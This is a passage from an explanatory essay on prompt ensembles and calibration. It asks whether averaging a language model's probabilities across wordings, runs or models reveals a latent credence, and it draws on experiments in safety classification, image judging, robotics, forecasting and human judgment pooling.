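| Always 0.403 | 0.666 | 0.685 |
| Mean of 15 prompts | 0.624 | 0.743 |
| One prompt, selected and recalibrated | 0.546 | 0.680 |
| Mean of 15 prompts, recalibrated | 0.566 | 0.651 |

On UnsafeBench, averaging lowers the log loss from 1.390 to 0.624, a gain of 0.766. Answering 0.5 every time would lower it by 0.697, 91% as much. On HoliSafe-Bench, the gain from averaging is larger, at 1.052, but the averaged prediction still scores worse than a constant 0.5. The median prompt scored worse than the constant 0.5 in all 14 comparisons, and even the best prompt did so in eight.

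The constant 0.403 is a harder baseline to beat, because it is a base rate calculated from labels. The mean beat it for six of the seven models on UnsafeBench but for only two on HoliSafe-Bench. The constant had lower calibration error than the mean on both benchmarks, by 0.022 to 0.109 on UnsafeBench and by 0.026 to 0.163 on HoliSafe-Bench. This is weak evidence about the quality of the predictions, since a constant's calibration error is its distance from the true share of unsafe inputs.

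The mean differs from a constant in its resolution, because its predictions vary with the input and tend to be higher for unsafe inputs. Its AUROC (here, the chance that an unsafe input gets a higher score than a safe one) averaged 0.731 over the 14 comparisons, while any constant has an AUROC of 0.5.

Most of that resolution was already present in the single prompts, however, so averaging improved the ranking only a little, though it improved the log loss enormously. The single prompts' average AUROC was 0.699, and the median prompt's was 0.722. The mean beat the median prompt in only nine of the 14 comparisons. A practical test gave a similar result. The researchers set thresholds that would flag 5% of safe training images, then applied them to the UnsafeBench test images. The mean detected 29.7% of the unsafe images, and a single prompt selected for this purpose detected 30.7%.

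### One recalibrated prompt

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so making every score less extreme with the same order-preserving rule does not change AUROC. Such a rule can therefore correct a single prompt's overconfidence without reducing resolution, but learning the rule requires labelled data.

For each model, Weng and colleagues tried all 15 prompts with four treatments: leaving the probabilities unchanged, dividing the log-odds by a constant (temperature scaling), fitting an S-shaped curve with two parameters (Platt scaling), and fitting a step function that never falls (isotonic regression). They picked the best of these 60 combinations by cross-validation, repeatedly fitting on four-fifths of the training images and scoring on the rest. They then recalibrated the 15-prompt mean by the same procedure.

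On the UnsafeBench test images, the single recalibrated prompt had a log loss of 0.546, compared with 0.566 for the recalibrated mean and 0.624 for the raw mean. It beat the recalibrated mean for all seven models and used one query per image instead of fifteen.

A correction that needs no labels reduced log loss much less. It shifted one reference prompt's log-odds so that they averaged zero over the test inputs, which lowered the prompt's log loss over the 14 comparisons only from 1.373 to 1.278. Such a shift changes all the log-odds by the same amount, so it doesn't reduce their spread. Its small effect again suggests that the main problem was excess confidence.

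The UnsafeBench result is hard to reconcile with the simplest form of the credence equation, which assumes independent errors of equal size under every wording. Recalibration applies one curve to all of a prompt's probabilities, so it can't remove errors that are too high on one image and too low on the next, but averaging over wordings can. If such errors were large and independent, the recalibrated mean should have beaten any single recalibrated prompt. The errors may instead have differed in size across wordings, and the selection may have found a wording with unusually small ones. In that case the model may still have a credence, but weighting the 15 wordings equally is not the best way to estimate it.

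The order reversed on HoliSafe-Bench, where the recalibrated mean had a log loss of 0.651 and the single prompt 0.680. The prompts and curves were fitted on UnsafeBench and not refitted. The mean was ahead for six of the seven models, and for four of them the lead was too large to be explained by the particular test inputs. Gemma 3 contributed about half of the average difference. Without it, the mean's lead would shrink from 0.029 to about 0.018.

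We would expect this reversal if each wording has its own errors, which vary with the kind of input, and averaging cancels some of them. Averaging over 15 prompts also protects against selecting a single prompt that suits UnsafeBench and little else. Any collection of predictors with different weaknesses would give that protection, so the reversal is a good reason to average when the data may change, but it is not evidence for a latent credence over a mixture of separate associations.

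### Why a few prompts recover most of the gain

The benefit of adding more prompts shrinks quickly. For Brier loss, we can calculate the share of the gain that a few prompts recover using algebra alone.

Take a pool of n prompts whose probabilities for a statement have average p̄ and dispersion D, and let an experimenter average k of them chosen at random. Write dᵢ for pᵢ − p̄. The subset's average differs from p̄ by the mean of its own dᵢ. Over all possible subsets this difference averages zero, because every prompt appears equally often, so the middle term vanishes as it did in the ambiguity decomposition:

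expected loss = (p̄ − y)² + expected value of (mean of the chosen dᵢ)².

To find the last term, square the sum of the chosen dᵢ. This produces squares dᵢ² and products dᵢdⱼ of different prompts. Any one prompt is in the subset with probability k/n, and any two are both in it with probability k(k − 1)/(n(n − 1)). Over the whole pool, the squares add up to nD. The products, with each pair counted in both orders, add up to −nD, because the dᵢ sum to zero and the square of zero is zero. The expected square of the sum is therefore

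kD − k(k − 1)D/(n − 1) = kD(n − k)/(n − 1).

Dividing by k² turns the sum into a mean:

expected extra loss = (D/k) × (n − k)/(n − 1).

This equals D for a single prompt and zero for the full pool. The share of the full gain that k prompts recover on average is

1 − (n − k)/(k(n − 1)) = n(k − 1)/(k(n − 1)).

For the three Danube predictions, two prompts recover 3 × 1/(2 × 2), or 75%, of the gain, which matches the losses found earlier.

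The share does not depend on the answer y or the dispersion D. The total gain is smaller when prompts are correlated, but three of 15 prompts still recover the same share of it. Because the share is the same for every question, it is also the same for a whole test. The table compares these shares with those that Weng and colleagues reported for log loss after evaluating every subset of each size.

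| Prompts out of 15 | Share of the Brier gain, from the formula | Share of the log-loss gain, as measured |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 71% | 60% |
| 5 | 86% | 76% |
| 7 | 92% | 83% |

The two columns should not be expected to agree, because they measure different things. The formula gives the average over subsets under Brier loss. The measured figures use log loss, under which the gain from averaging depends on the answers, and they follow the median subset in each comparison, starting from the median single prompt. The gap between the columns is therefore not evidence that something other than averaging contributed to the gain.

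One or two hesitant prompts may explain the gap. The median log loss was 0.831 with seven prompts but 0.684 with ten, the same as with all 15. A random subset of seven contains any particular prompt 47% of the time, and a subset of ten 67% of the time, so a prompt that greatly lowers the loss would be missing from most subsets of seven but present in most subsets of ten. The best tenth of the three-prompt subsets also had log losses of about 0.661 or lower, which is better than averaging all 15. This is only an inference from the summary figures, but it fits the finding that a hesitant prompt can help under log loss even if its labels are often wrong.

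Networks that use no prompts show the same levelling off. The 100 El Niño networks in *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* differ only in their random starting points and the order of their training data. The scores of their averaged forecasts improved until about 10 to 20 networks were included, then flattened. For a pool of 100, the formula gives ten members 91% of the Brier gain from averaging them all, and twenty members 96%. For Brier loss, any pool of predictions that disagree produces such a curve, whether or not there is an underlying credence for the average to approach.

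### Image judges and causal questions

Mingjian Jiang and colleagues proposed averaging over prompts to calibrate language models in 2023, and Francesco Tonolini and colleagues added weights learned from labelled examples in 2024. Later experiments have applied these ideas to other tasks. How much of each gain was guaranteed depends on the baseline.

In *Calibrating MLLM-as-a-judge via Multimodal Bayesian Prompt Ensembles*, Slyman, Tanjim and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o which of two computer-generated images people would prefer, for 14,400 pairs with known human preferences. In the setting they report most fully, they used 20 labelled pairs to choose or weight ten prompts.

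| | Brier loss | Log loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt at random | 0.271 | 1.002 | 66.7% |
| Most accurate prompt on the labelled pairs | 0.152 | 0.618 | 81.2% |
| Plain mean | 0.151 | 0.473 | 80.4% |
| Weights learned for all images together | 0.147 | 0.547 | 81.0% |
| Weights learned for each group of similar images | 0.135 | 0.430 | 82.0% |

The plain mean lowers the Brier loss by 0.120 compared with a random prompt. If that prompt is typical of the pool, the whole drop equals the dispersion and could be predicted without the human preferences. Compared with a prompt picked using just 20 labelled pairs, the mean lowers the Brier loss by only 0.001 and is slightly less accurate. Its log loss is still much lower, as it was in Weng and colleagues' experiment, which is consistent with fewer confident mistakes. The further improvement from weighting prompts by the kind of image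 is not guaranteed, and it suggests that different wordings work better for different images. For example, a prompt that cast the model as a landscape artist got the most weight for pictures of fields and skies.

Slyman and colleagues also built pairs in which neither image should be preferable, so an unbiased judge should be 50% confident. With ten prompts, average confidence was 83.9% for a randomly chosen prompt and 65.6% when the prompts' probabilities were averaged. They interpret this drop as appropriate caution. But averaging always gives lower confidence than the prompts have on average when they disagree about which image is better, even if one clearly is.

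Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues (2026), in *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*, asked 12 models whether one variable directly causes another. They used five prompts, which varied in more than wording, since some added definitions, worked examples or a request to reason first. They measured confidence as the share of the five prompts that supported the majority answer. This share is an average of ones and zeros, so its Brier loss cannot exceed the prompts' average error rate.

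Kumar and colleagues instead compared the share of agreeing prompts with the confidence computed from a single prompt's token probabilities, where no guarantee applies. For the larger models, the share had a Brier loss of 0.127, against 0.346 for the token probabilities. Its AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones was 0.772, against 0.582. None of the differences between methods was statistically significant after correction, but the test had almost no chance of finding one that was. With six data sets, the lowest possible p-value is about 0.031. Correcting for the six possible comparisons among four methods multiplies that by six, to 0.1875, which is the lowest corrected value the researchers found.

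### Robots

*Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zollo and Zemel, 2025) studies models that turn camera images and an instruction into movements of a simulated robot arm. The models choose each movement as a series of tokens, and Zollo and Zemel used the average probability of the chosen tokens as the confidence that the robot would complete the task. They averaged this confidence over 20 rewordings of each instruction, such as "Grasp the black bowl" for "Pick up the black bowl". The robot always acted on the original instruction.

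The baseline was the confidence under the original instruction. Jensen's inequality guarantees only that the mean confidence scores at least as well as the rewordings do on average, so it does not guarantee an improvement over this baseline. Averaging still lowered the log loss in all 12 combinations of model and task set, and the Brier loss in 11. In the twelfth, with a model called MolmoAct, the Brier loss rose from 0.1337 to 0.1338. The reductions in Brier loss were small, at most 0.012. On one task set, averaging lowered the Brier loss of OpenVLA, the main model, from 0.150 to 0.145 and its calibration error by 40%.

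Constants are a demanding control here too. A constant equal to the success rate s has a Brier loss of s(1 − s). OpenVLA succeeded in 82.8% of the trials in that task set, so always reporting 0.828 would give a loss of 0.142, which is lower than the ensemble's. The constant has the lower loss in nine of the 12 combinations. The comparison favours the constant, because it uses the success rate of the trials it predicts, but it still shows that the averaged confidence was only weakly related to which trials would succeed.

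Rewording an instruction also often changes which movement the probability refers to. OpenVLA chose exactly the same first arm movement under a rewording as under the original instruction in only 10% to 43% of cases, depending on the task set, although most of the differences were small. The average therefore combines confidences in slightly different movements. Treating them as readings of one credence requires assuming that they all measure the chance that the robot will complete the task.

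### Repeated forecasts

Running one prompt several times can also produce an ensemble. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, built a forecasting system in which a language model searches the web for up to ten steps, updating a probability and a written summary of the evidence as it goes. He ran it five times on each of 400 questions about real events and measured how the score improved as he averaged more of the runs.

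The baseline for this curve was a single run picked at random, so averaging the probabilities was guaranteed to improve the score. The curve's shape was also largely guaranteed. Murphy calculated the expected loss over subsets of the five runs, and the formula for a pool of five gives 62.5% of the full five-run Brier gain for two runs, 83% for three and 94% for four. He converts the loss to an index, 100 × (1 − √Brier), which changes the scale but not the direction. Averaging the log-odds gave slightly better scores than averaging the probabilities, which was an empirical result.

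Murphy compared the complete system with a tougher baseline that uses no language model. This baseline gives the market price for questions that people bet on and the historical base rate for the others. The system scored 73.3 and the baseline 69.9, a significant difference. The comparison tests the searching and reasoning along with the averaging, so we can't infer from it how much the averaging contributed.

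Forecasts can improve even as the gain from averaging shrinks. When Murphy had Gemini 3.1 Pro keep its running summary, the standard deviation between runs on market questions fell from 0.094 to 0.030, so averaging had far less variance to remove. Yet the five-run averages improved by 5.3 points on the index, equivalent to a fall in Brier loss from about 0.045 to 0.025.

One of Murphy's examples shows that runs can differ because one of them has found relevant information. The question was whether the website WorldAtlas.com would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025, and it did not. The five forecasts had a mean of 0.57 and a standard deviation of 0.20, so averaging them lowered the Brier loss from about 0.365, the mean for the individual runs, to 0.325. One run had given 0.28, for a loss of 0.078. Only that run's reasoning included the fact that the site used static map images,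 which someone would have to edit by hand, and the average gave its forecast a weight of one-fifth.

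## Whether the answers share one source or draw on several

In Murphy's WorldAtlas example, one run forecast better than the other four because it had found a fact the others missed. The credence equation treats that difference as error, like a random slip, and averaging lowers the Brier loss by the dispersion in either case. But differences in knowledge don't affect calibration and resolution in the same way as random errors. Psychologists studying human judges worked out how the effects differ in the 1990s, and their theory suggests a test for prompts.

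### A hidden confidence disturbed by error

Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, tried to resolve a contradiction between two lines of research. People's probabilities seemed too cautious in studies of how they revised their opinions given evidence, but too extreme in studies that checked their probabilities against the facts. Erev and colleagues reanalysed three studies and obtained both results from the same data by changing the method of analysis.

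In their model, a stated probability R depends on a hidden base confidence X and a random error E:

R = g(X, E)

The base confidence X is what a person's search of memory would produce for a statement if nothing disturbed it. The function g turns it into an answer, which rises with X. The credence equation is the special case in which the error is added to X.

Suppose a researcher collects all the statements that someone rated at 0.9. Some got that rating only because an error pushed it up, so fewer than 90% are likely to be true, and the person looks overconfident. If the researcher instead collects events with an objective probability of 0.9, errors have more room to push the answers down than up. The average answer is then likely to be below 0.9, and the same person looks underconfident.

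In 1997, Wallsten, Budescu, Erev and Adele Diederich extended the model to several judges, giving each judge j a base confidence Xⱼ, an error Eⱼ and a function gⱼ. The effect of averaging depends on how the judges' base confidences are related. In *Understanding pooled subjective probability estimates* (2001), Wallsten and Diederich proved what happens in two extreme cases.

### The two limiting cases

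In one case, the base confidences are independent given the truth, which means that once we know whether a statement is true, knowing one judge's confidence doesn't help us predict another's. Suppose also that the errors are independent, and that the average answer is t for true statements and 1 − t for false ones, with t above 0.5. By the law of large numbers, the mean of many judges' answers approaches t for every true statement and 1 − t for every false one. A mean above 0.5 then almost guarantees that the statement is true, so resolution becomes perfect. But the mean is underconfident, because it stays near t for true statements instead of moving to 1.

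The forecasters with clues, from the discussion of calibration, are an example of this case. Each has a separate clue that points the right way 80% of the time, and answers 0.8 or 0.2 accordingly. The average answer to a true statement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. With enough forecasters, the means cluster around 0.68 and 0.32, although all the statements near 0.68 are true and all those near 0.32 are false.

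In the other case, all the answers come from one base confidence x and differ only through error. Their mean approaches the expected answer for that x. Averaging removes scatter, which can improve resolution, but it cannot separate a true statement from a false one with the same x. It also doesn't guarantee better calibration. If someone turns a base confidence of 0.8 into answers scattered around 0.94, the mean approaches 0.94.

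For comparison, suppose one forecaster has one clue and a base confidence of 0.8 or 0.2. Each time someone asks, the forecaster answers 1 or 0, and the chance of a 1 equals the base confidence. Half of the statements are true, as before.

| Answers averaged | Separate clues: miscalibration | Separate clues: resolution | Separate clues: Brier loss | One clue: miscalibration | One clue: resolution | One clue: Brier loss |
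|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.160 | 0.102 | 0.032 | 0.320 |
| 3 | 0.037 | 0.165 | 0.122 | 0.023 | 0.060 | 0.213 |
| 15 | 0.103 | 0.246 | 0.106 | 0.009 | 0.089 | 0.171 |
| No limit | 0.102 | 0.250 | 0.102 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.160 |

Averaging lowers the loss by 0.160 when the answers share one clue and by 0.058 when they draw on separate clues, so a large gain isn't a sign of many sources. With separate clues, resolution rises to its maximum of 0.25 while calibration gets worse. With one clue, calibration improves, but resolution stops at 0.09 however many answers are averaged.

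### Countries and skeletons

Ariely, Au and colleagues (2000), in *The Effects of Averaging Subjective Probability Estimates Between and Within Judges*, looked for these patterns in two existing data sets and one new experiment.

The first set came from 60 students in Uppsala who answered 120 questions about randomly chosen pairs of countries, such as which had the larger population, and stated their confidence in each answer. Ariely and colleagues converted these confidence ratings into probabilities for true and false statements and averaged them over groups of different sizes.

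| People averaged | Miscalibration | Resolution | Brier loss | Statements on the correct side of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.085 | 0.174 | 82% |
| 6 | 0.034 | 0.136 | 0.148 | 90% |
| 60 | 0.056 | 0.164 | 0.142 | 95% |

This is a weaker form of the pattern for separate sources. Resolution nearly doubled and the averages became underconfident, but resolution stayed well short of 0.25. The students' answers were not independent given the truth, since the correlation between two students averaged 0.40. Johnson, Budescu and Wallsten (2001), in *Averaging probability judgments*, simulated violations of this independence and found that they mainly slow the approach to perfect resolution. With a correlation of 0.30, increasing the number of simulated judges from one to 32 raised the share of statements placed on the correct side of 0.5 from 73% to 93%. With a correlation of 0.60,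 the share rose from 72% to 84%.

The average correlation alone doesn't determine how much averaging helps, however. Another 60 students answered questions that volunteers had picked as good tests of general knowledge. Their answers had a lower average correlation, 0.30, yet averaging raised the share on the correct side only from 65% to 75%. Ariely and colleagues suspect that picking questions to test people makes the answers depend on one another in ways the correlation doesn't capture. For example, trick questions lead many people to the same mistake.

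The second set came from an experiment designed to give everyone the same information. Participants imagined skeletons at an archaeological site and learned to tell men's from women's by bone density, given as a five-digit number. The densities for the two sexes followed bell curves one standard deviation apart, so nobody could tell the sexes apart perfectly. Each participant then saw the same densities and gave the probability that each skeleton was a man's.

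Here the averages settled on the correct probabilities as the group grew from one person to 20. To measure how well the answers separated men from women, Ariely and colleagues divided the gap between the average answers for the two sexes by the answers' standard deviation. This ratio rose only from 0.945 to 0.988, while in the countries data the equivalent ratio rose from 1.35 to 2.18. (The ratio is a safer guide than the Brier loss that they report for 20 people, 0.149. Even someone who knew both bell curves exactly would expect a loss of about 0.199.)

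### Within one person and between two

In the new experiment, 64 people in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, judged statements about 100 random pairs of large American cities, such as "Atlanta had more people than Buffalo in 1992." Each statement appeared twice, at least 100 trials apart. Ariely and colleagues paired the participants at random, then averaged either one person's two answers to a statement or one person's first answer and their partner's second.

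| | Miscalibration | Resolution | Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual answers | 0.040 | 0.038 | 0.252 |
| Average within a person | 0.047 | 0.047 | 0.250 |
| Average between two people | 0.034 | 0.051 | 0.234 |

The table shows almost no gain from averaging one person's answers, but its losses are unsuitable for checking the ambiguity decomposition because they describe grouped answers. Ariely and colleagues sorted the answers into 11 categories to calculate calibration and resolution, and every loss in the table equals 0.25 plus miscalibration minus resolution, to within rounding. The exact gain from averaging two answers is a quarter of the squared difference between them. A person's repeated answers had a correlation of 0.66. If their standard deviation was between 0.3 and 0.4, in line with the spread the researchers reported, the average gain should have been about 0.02, ten times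 the figure in the table.

Categories a tenth wide would normally change a loss by much less than 0.002, so some other step in the calculation probably contributed to the shortfall. Whatever its cause, the shortfall is not a counterexample to Jensen's inequality, which holds for every pair of answers.

The last two rows are easier to compare because the researchers calculated both in the same way. Both rows use the same four answers from each pair of people but combine them differently. The members' average loss is therefore the same in both, so in an exact calculation the advantage of averaging between people would equal the extra dispersion.

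Ariely and colleagues found this advantage interesting because answers from two people seemed almost as strongly correlated (0.57) as repeated answers from one person (0.66). But they calculated the 0.57 after averaging each person's repeated answers, which removes some of the error. The correlation between single answers from two people would be about 0.47.

The identity doesn't determine how the advantage divides between calibration and resolution. Ariely and colleagues had predicted that averaging different people's answers would give better resolution, and it did, by 0.004. Most of the advantage came from better calibration (0.013), which they had not predicted.

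The same thing happened as the number of people averaged rose from one to 64. Miscalibration fell from between 0.03 and 0.04 to almost zero, while resolution rose only to about 0.05. The share of statements on the correct side of 0.5 rose from 65% to 71%. The individuals had been overconfident, and averaging corrected this without producing the underconfidence that the theory predicts for separate sources. So although the estimates came from 64 different people, the curves look more like those of a single source.

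### A test for prompts

An experimenter could make the same comparison for a language model by asking it a large set of questions in 15 wordings each, averaging the answers over random subsets of every size from one to 15, and calculating calibration and resolution at each size. The Brier loss alone would not reveal the cause of the disagreement between answers, because its average over random subsets changes with subset size by the same formula whatever the cause.

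Two other curves would help interpret this one. The first would average repeated runs of the same model under one wording, so that only random sampling differs. The second would average answers from different models of similar accuracy, all under one wording. If changing the wording merely disturbs one base confidence, the resolution of the average across wordings should level off about where it does for repeated runs. If it leads the model to draw on different knowledge, resolution should rise further, perhaps as far as it does for different models.

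Calibration is harder to interpret. Models are often overconfident, which can hide the move towards underconfidence, as the experiment with cities shows. Recalibrating the single answers first doesn't solve the problem because, by Gneiting and Ranjan's theorem, every average of differing calibrated forecasts is underconfident. In the example with one clue, recalibration would turn the answers of 1 and 0 into 0.68 and 0.32. When the clue points to "true", many such answers would average 0.608, although 80% of those statements are true. Underconfidence can therefore appear whether the answers share one source or draw on several, so the level at which resolution stops rising is the better guide.

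The amount of underconfidence in the average may still help show whether the answers share one source. In *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014), the best distance to push an average away from 0.5 depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps. Ariely and colleagues similarly advise treating the average as too cautious if the judges have mostly separate information, and as roughly right if they have the same information. An experimenter could measure the best distance for each of the three curves.

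### What existing experiments cover

No published experiment seems to have run this test in full, though the measurements are routine. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), for example, divides one model's Brier loss into calibration and resolution. Weng and colleagues' experiment included most of what the test requires. Averaging over wordings improved the ranking of the images only a little, as one would expect from a single source, but they did not combine different models, so there is no second curve for comparison.

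The study closest to this test used quantities instead of probabilities. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.51 million answers from 15 open models to questions that call for a rough estimate, and measured errors in powers of ten. They divided each error into the model's average error on the question, which all its answers share, and a remainder. For the median model, the shared part accounted for 90.6% of the variance, and averaging 30 answers reduced the typical error by only 1.7%. The errors of two answers correlated at about 0.91 when the answers came from the same model and about 0.59 when they came from different models. Combining answers from five models of similar accuracy gave 6.6% less error than combining five answers from one of those models, but it did not beat combining five answers from the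 best model.

These repeated answers fit the model of one base confidence with independent errors, as expected, since every member of a team received the same prompt. Fortuna and Bertalanič also raised the sampling temperature, which makes a model choose less probable tokens more often. The spread within teams more than quadrupled, but the team's error changed by about 1% at most.

The study came closest to testing wording by giving each member of a mixed team its own template for breaking the problem into steps. The team's error fell by 4.6% and the shared part of the error by 10%. This suggests that different instructions can bring out different knowledge, but the improvement was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the six comparisons in that part of the study.

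Studies of probabilities mostly report only total scores. Averaging ten runs of GPT-5.1 with web search lowered the Brier loss from 0.152 to 0.142 in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026). If the runs were independent for each question, an unlimited number would lower it only to about 0.141. The gains also levelled off in *AIA Forecaster*, where scores improved sharply from one forecast to five and modestly from five to 15. Neither paper's result shows how much of the improvement was in resolution. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), combining prompts hardly helped, because the models stated similar probabilities under every prompt.

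*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* compares repeated forecasts from one model with forecasts from different models, using a log score on 113 questions. The best team of five forecasts took two from a specially trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. The rules allowed at most three forecasts from any one model, so a team of five had to mix models, which weakens the paper's point that the best team never relied on a single one. A more telling result is that Grok 4 was the hardest model to replace, although it ranked third when scored alone.

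### What each result would mean

If averaging over different wordings reached a clearly higher resolution than averaging over repeated runs, the answers to those wordings would probably be based on different knowledge. This would count against the simplest version of a latent credence, in which the answer to every wording is the same underlying number plus error. Averaging such answers can't separate true statements from false ones better than that number does.

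A defender could reply that the model's real credence is the one all its knowledge supports, and that each wording of the question draws on only part of that knowledge. But then no single prompt elicits that credence, and the combined number might not exist until the experimenter calculates it.

If resolution levelled off at the same point when averaging over different wordings as when averaging over repeated runs, the result would be consistent with a latent credence but would not establish one. A model with no single degree of belief might draw on the same mixture of associations under every wording, which would produce the same result.

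The test could also fail to separate the two explanations if averaging different models didn't improve resolution either. Many models learn from similar text, and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between different models' forecasting errors. At that correlation, averaging three models is equivalent to averaging about 1.2 independent ones.

Averaging different models also helps only if they have some relevant knowledge. On the 94 questions in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* that were settled after the models' training, the plain mean of 15 models ranked true statements above false ones no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.498. A regression fitted to earlier questions reached 0.633, partly by giving nine of the models negative weights, so the models' answers did contain some information that plain averaging lost.

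### How one model can resemble several judges

In the theory, separate judges matter only because they have separate information, which one network can also supply. One wording of the Danube question might lead the network to recall a list of countries, another the capitals on the river, and a third a passage about its drainage basin. If each of these leads to the right answer more often than not, and their errors are independent, the three wordings act like three judges. Each wording then has its own base confidence, although all three use the same network. Vul and Pashler's participants may have done something similar if they recalled different facts three weeks later.

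The skeleton task shows the opposite. Its participants had separate minds, but their answers behaved like repeated answers from one base confidence because they had learned from the same bell curves. The curves measure how much information the answers share, which need not match the number of beliefs behind them.

An experimenter could reduce this ambiguity by controlling the information, as the skeleton task did. One version would put all the relevant evidence in every prompt and vary only the wording. Another would ask the same questions without the evidence, so the model had to rely on the knowledge each wording brought up. If the wordings reached higher resolution than repeated runs only in the second version, the extra resolution would probably come from differences in that knowledge. If they did so in both, the wordings might instead be leading the model to interpret the same evidence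 differently.

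## What would count as evidence for a latent credence

A finding supports a latent credence only if it is more likely in a model that has one than in a model that doesn't. The Brier gain from averaging does not meet this condition, because the spread of the answers determines its size. Other findings might, but it is hard to establish that a language model has credences at all. Keeling and Street describe this difficulty in three claims about what researchers mean by a model's credence, whether models have credences, and whether current methods measure them.

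### Keeling and Street's three claims

Keeling and Street first claim that researchers generally mean it literally when they attribute credences to models. They reject two other readings. The attributions can't be shorthand for token probabilities, because researchers attribute confidence in statements about the world and not only in which token comes next. Researchers also want more than well-calibrated numbers. Many want honest models, and some warn that a model could be calibrated by imitating a calibrated person. That warning makes sense only if they are interested in the model's own confidence.

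The second claim is that models plausibly have credences but that the evidence is inconclusive. The best argument for credences is an inference to the best explanation, which accepts a hypothesis because it explains the evidence better than its rivals do. For example, a model can move through a simulated environment with commands such as "move left" and then describe the layout. Degrees of confidence about the layout would explain this, but the model might instead be predicting the next word from statistical patterns in language.

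Keeling and Street give some weight to probes, small networks trained to read information from a model's hidden states. Probes can distinguish true statements from false ones better than chance, but a state that correlates with truth need not be a belief. If a model had stronger desires about true statements than about false ones, a probe could succeed by reading the desires. A state could also mark a statement as true or false without representing any degree of confidence.

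The third claim is that current methods might miss a model's credences even if it has them. Each percentage a model states is one random draw from several it could have stated. Repeating the question reveals the whole distribution, but the distribution depends on the temperature setting and on any rule that excludes unlikely tokens. Keeling and Street think experimenters can avoid this distortion by using the temperature from training and excluding no tokens. Even then, nobody has described a mechanism that would make a credence reliably show up in the spread of answers.

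The objection they raise about repeated answers to one prompt also applies to averages over prompts. The choice of prompts affects the average much as the temperature affects the spread. If the Danube ensemble had two more wordings that gave 0.9, its average would be 0.72 instead of 0.6. Temperature has a natural default, but there is no obvious default set of prompts. An experimenter could weight each wording by how often people use it, but would still have to explain why the average answer to a typical questioner is the model's credence.

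### Replies and rival definitions

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, define a model's credence directly. They ask "Is it the case that p?" and add up the probabilities of every reply that assents, such as "yes" and "yeah", and of every reply that dissents. The credence is

cr(p) = assent / (assent + dissent).

The formula for p used throughout the Danube example is their approximation, which counts only "Yes" and "No". They leave out hedged replies such as "It seems to me to be unlikely" because a hedge comments on the speaker's own confidence. If hedges helped to define the credence, one could no longer ask whether a model's hedges match its credence. This is a reasonable answer to Keeling and Street, who thought it arbitrary to drop hedged replies, but the definition still relies on one wording of the question.

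Hofweber and colleagues also doubt that every model has beliefs to measure. A belief is defective if it is false, but the internal states of a model trained only to predict text are defective only if they predict badly. Further training that rewards truthful answers can change this. On their view, Llama 2's Chat model is a better candidate for having beliefs than its Base model, although *Mapping from Meaning* found that the Chat model was more sensitive to wording.

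Other philosophers take seriously the possibility that models have beliefs or other mental states. *Still no lie detector for language models* (2025) rejects several arguments that models cannot have beliefs and treats the question as empirical. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) defends attributing some mental states to models without claiming that they have rich mental lives. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes four criteria for an internal representation of belief (accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use) and warns against relying on any single one.

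How much a test can show also depends on what a credence is. Keeling and Street take it to be a real mental state that helps cause behaviour. Smolin and Wilder discuss a less demanding view, from the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, on which a system has certain beliefs and desires if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them. Successful prediction is therefore enough to establish a credence on this view, while on Keeling and Street's view it is evidence for a cause that someone still has to find.

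### Convergence and accuracy

Suppose an experimenter keeps adding prompts and the average settles on 0.6. The average over any fixed population of prompts will settle on some value whether or not the model has a credence, as the average of the random number generators does. A different population could give a different value, so the stability of the average is not evidence of whether 0.6 reflects the model or the choice of prompts.

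Accuracy is not enough either, because a belief can be wrong. Suppose someone is 90% confident that Sydney is the capital of Australia. A perfect measurement of this credence returns 0.9 and has a Brier loss of 0.81. A method that returned 0.1 would have a loss of only 0.01, but it would be far from what the person believes. An average over prompts could likewise get closer to the truth by moving away from the model's credence.

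Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, found that a less accurate measure of a model's confidence can still help to predict its behaviour. They gave four models 1,000 multiple-choice questions and measured each model's confidence in its answers twice, once from the token probabilities and once by showing the model its answer and asking it to rate its confidence in words. They then asked the questions again and let the models decline to answer. The ratings in words were worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, but in all four models they helped to predict when the model would decline, even after the token probabilities were taken into account.

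### Additivity

A coherent believer's credences in a statement and its negation sum to 1. Averages over prompts often do too, for trivial reasons. If each prompt's two probabilities sum to 1, so do the two averages. Dividing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" by their total also makes the results sum to 1 for any model.

A real test puts the statement and its negation in separate prompts, for example "Does the Danube flow through ten countries?" and "Is it false that the Danube flows through ten countries?" *Beyond Calibration* (2026) applied such tests to Jev, a model that outputs probabilities for decisions directly, and to the language model Qwen3.8-27B. Jev's answers violated the rule for negations by 0.064. Qwen's violated it by 0.122 when it stated its probabilities and by 0.293 when they were read from the first token.

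Including negated prompts in the ensemble would spoil the test, because the averages for a statement and its negation would sum to 1 whatever the model answered. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.6 in a statement but leans towards "Yes" by 0.1 on every question. It gives the statement 0.7 and the negation 0.5, which sum to 1.2. Subtracting the second answer from 1 gives another estimate for the statement, 0.5, and the average of 0.7 and 0.5 is 0.6. This cancels the lean, but the same procedure gives the negation 0.4, so the two averages sum to 1.

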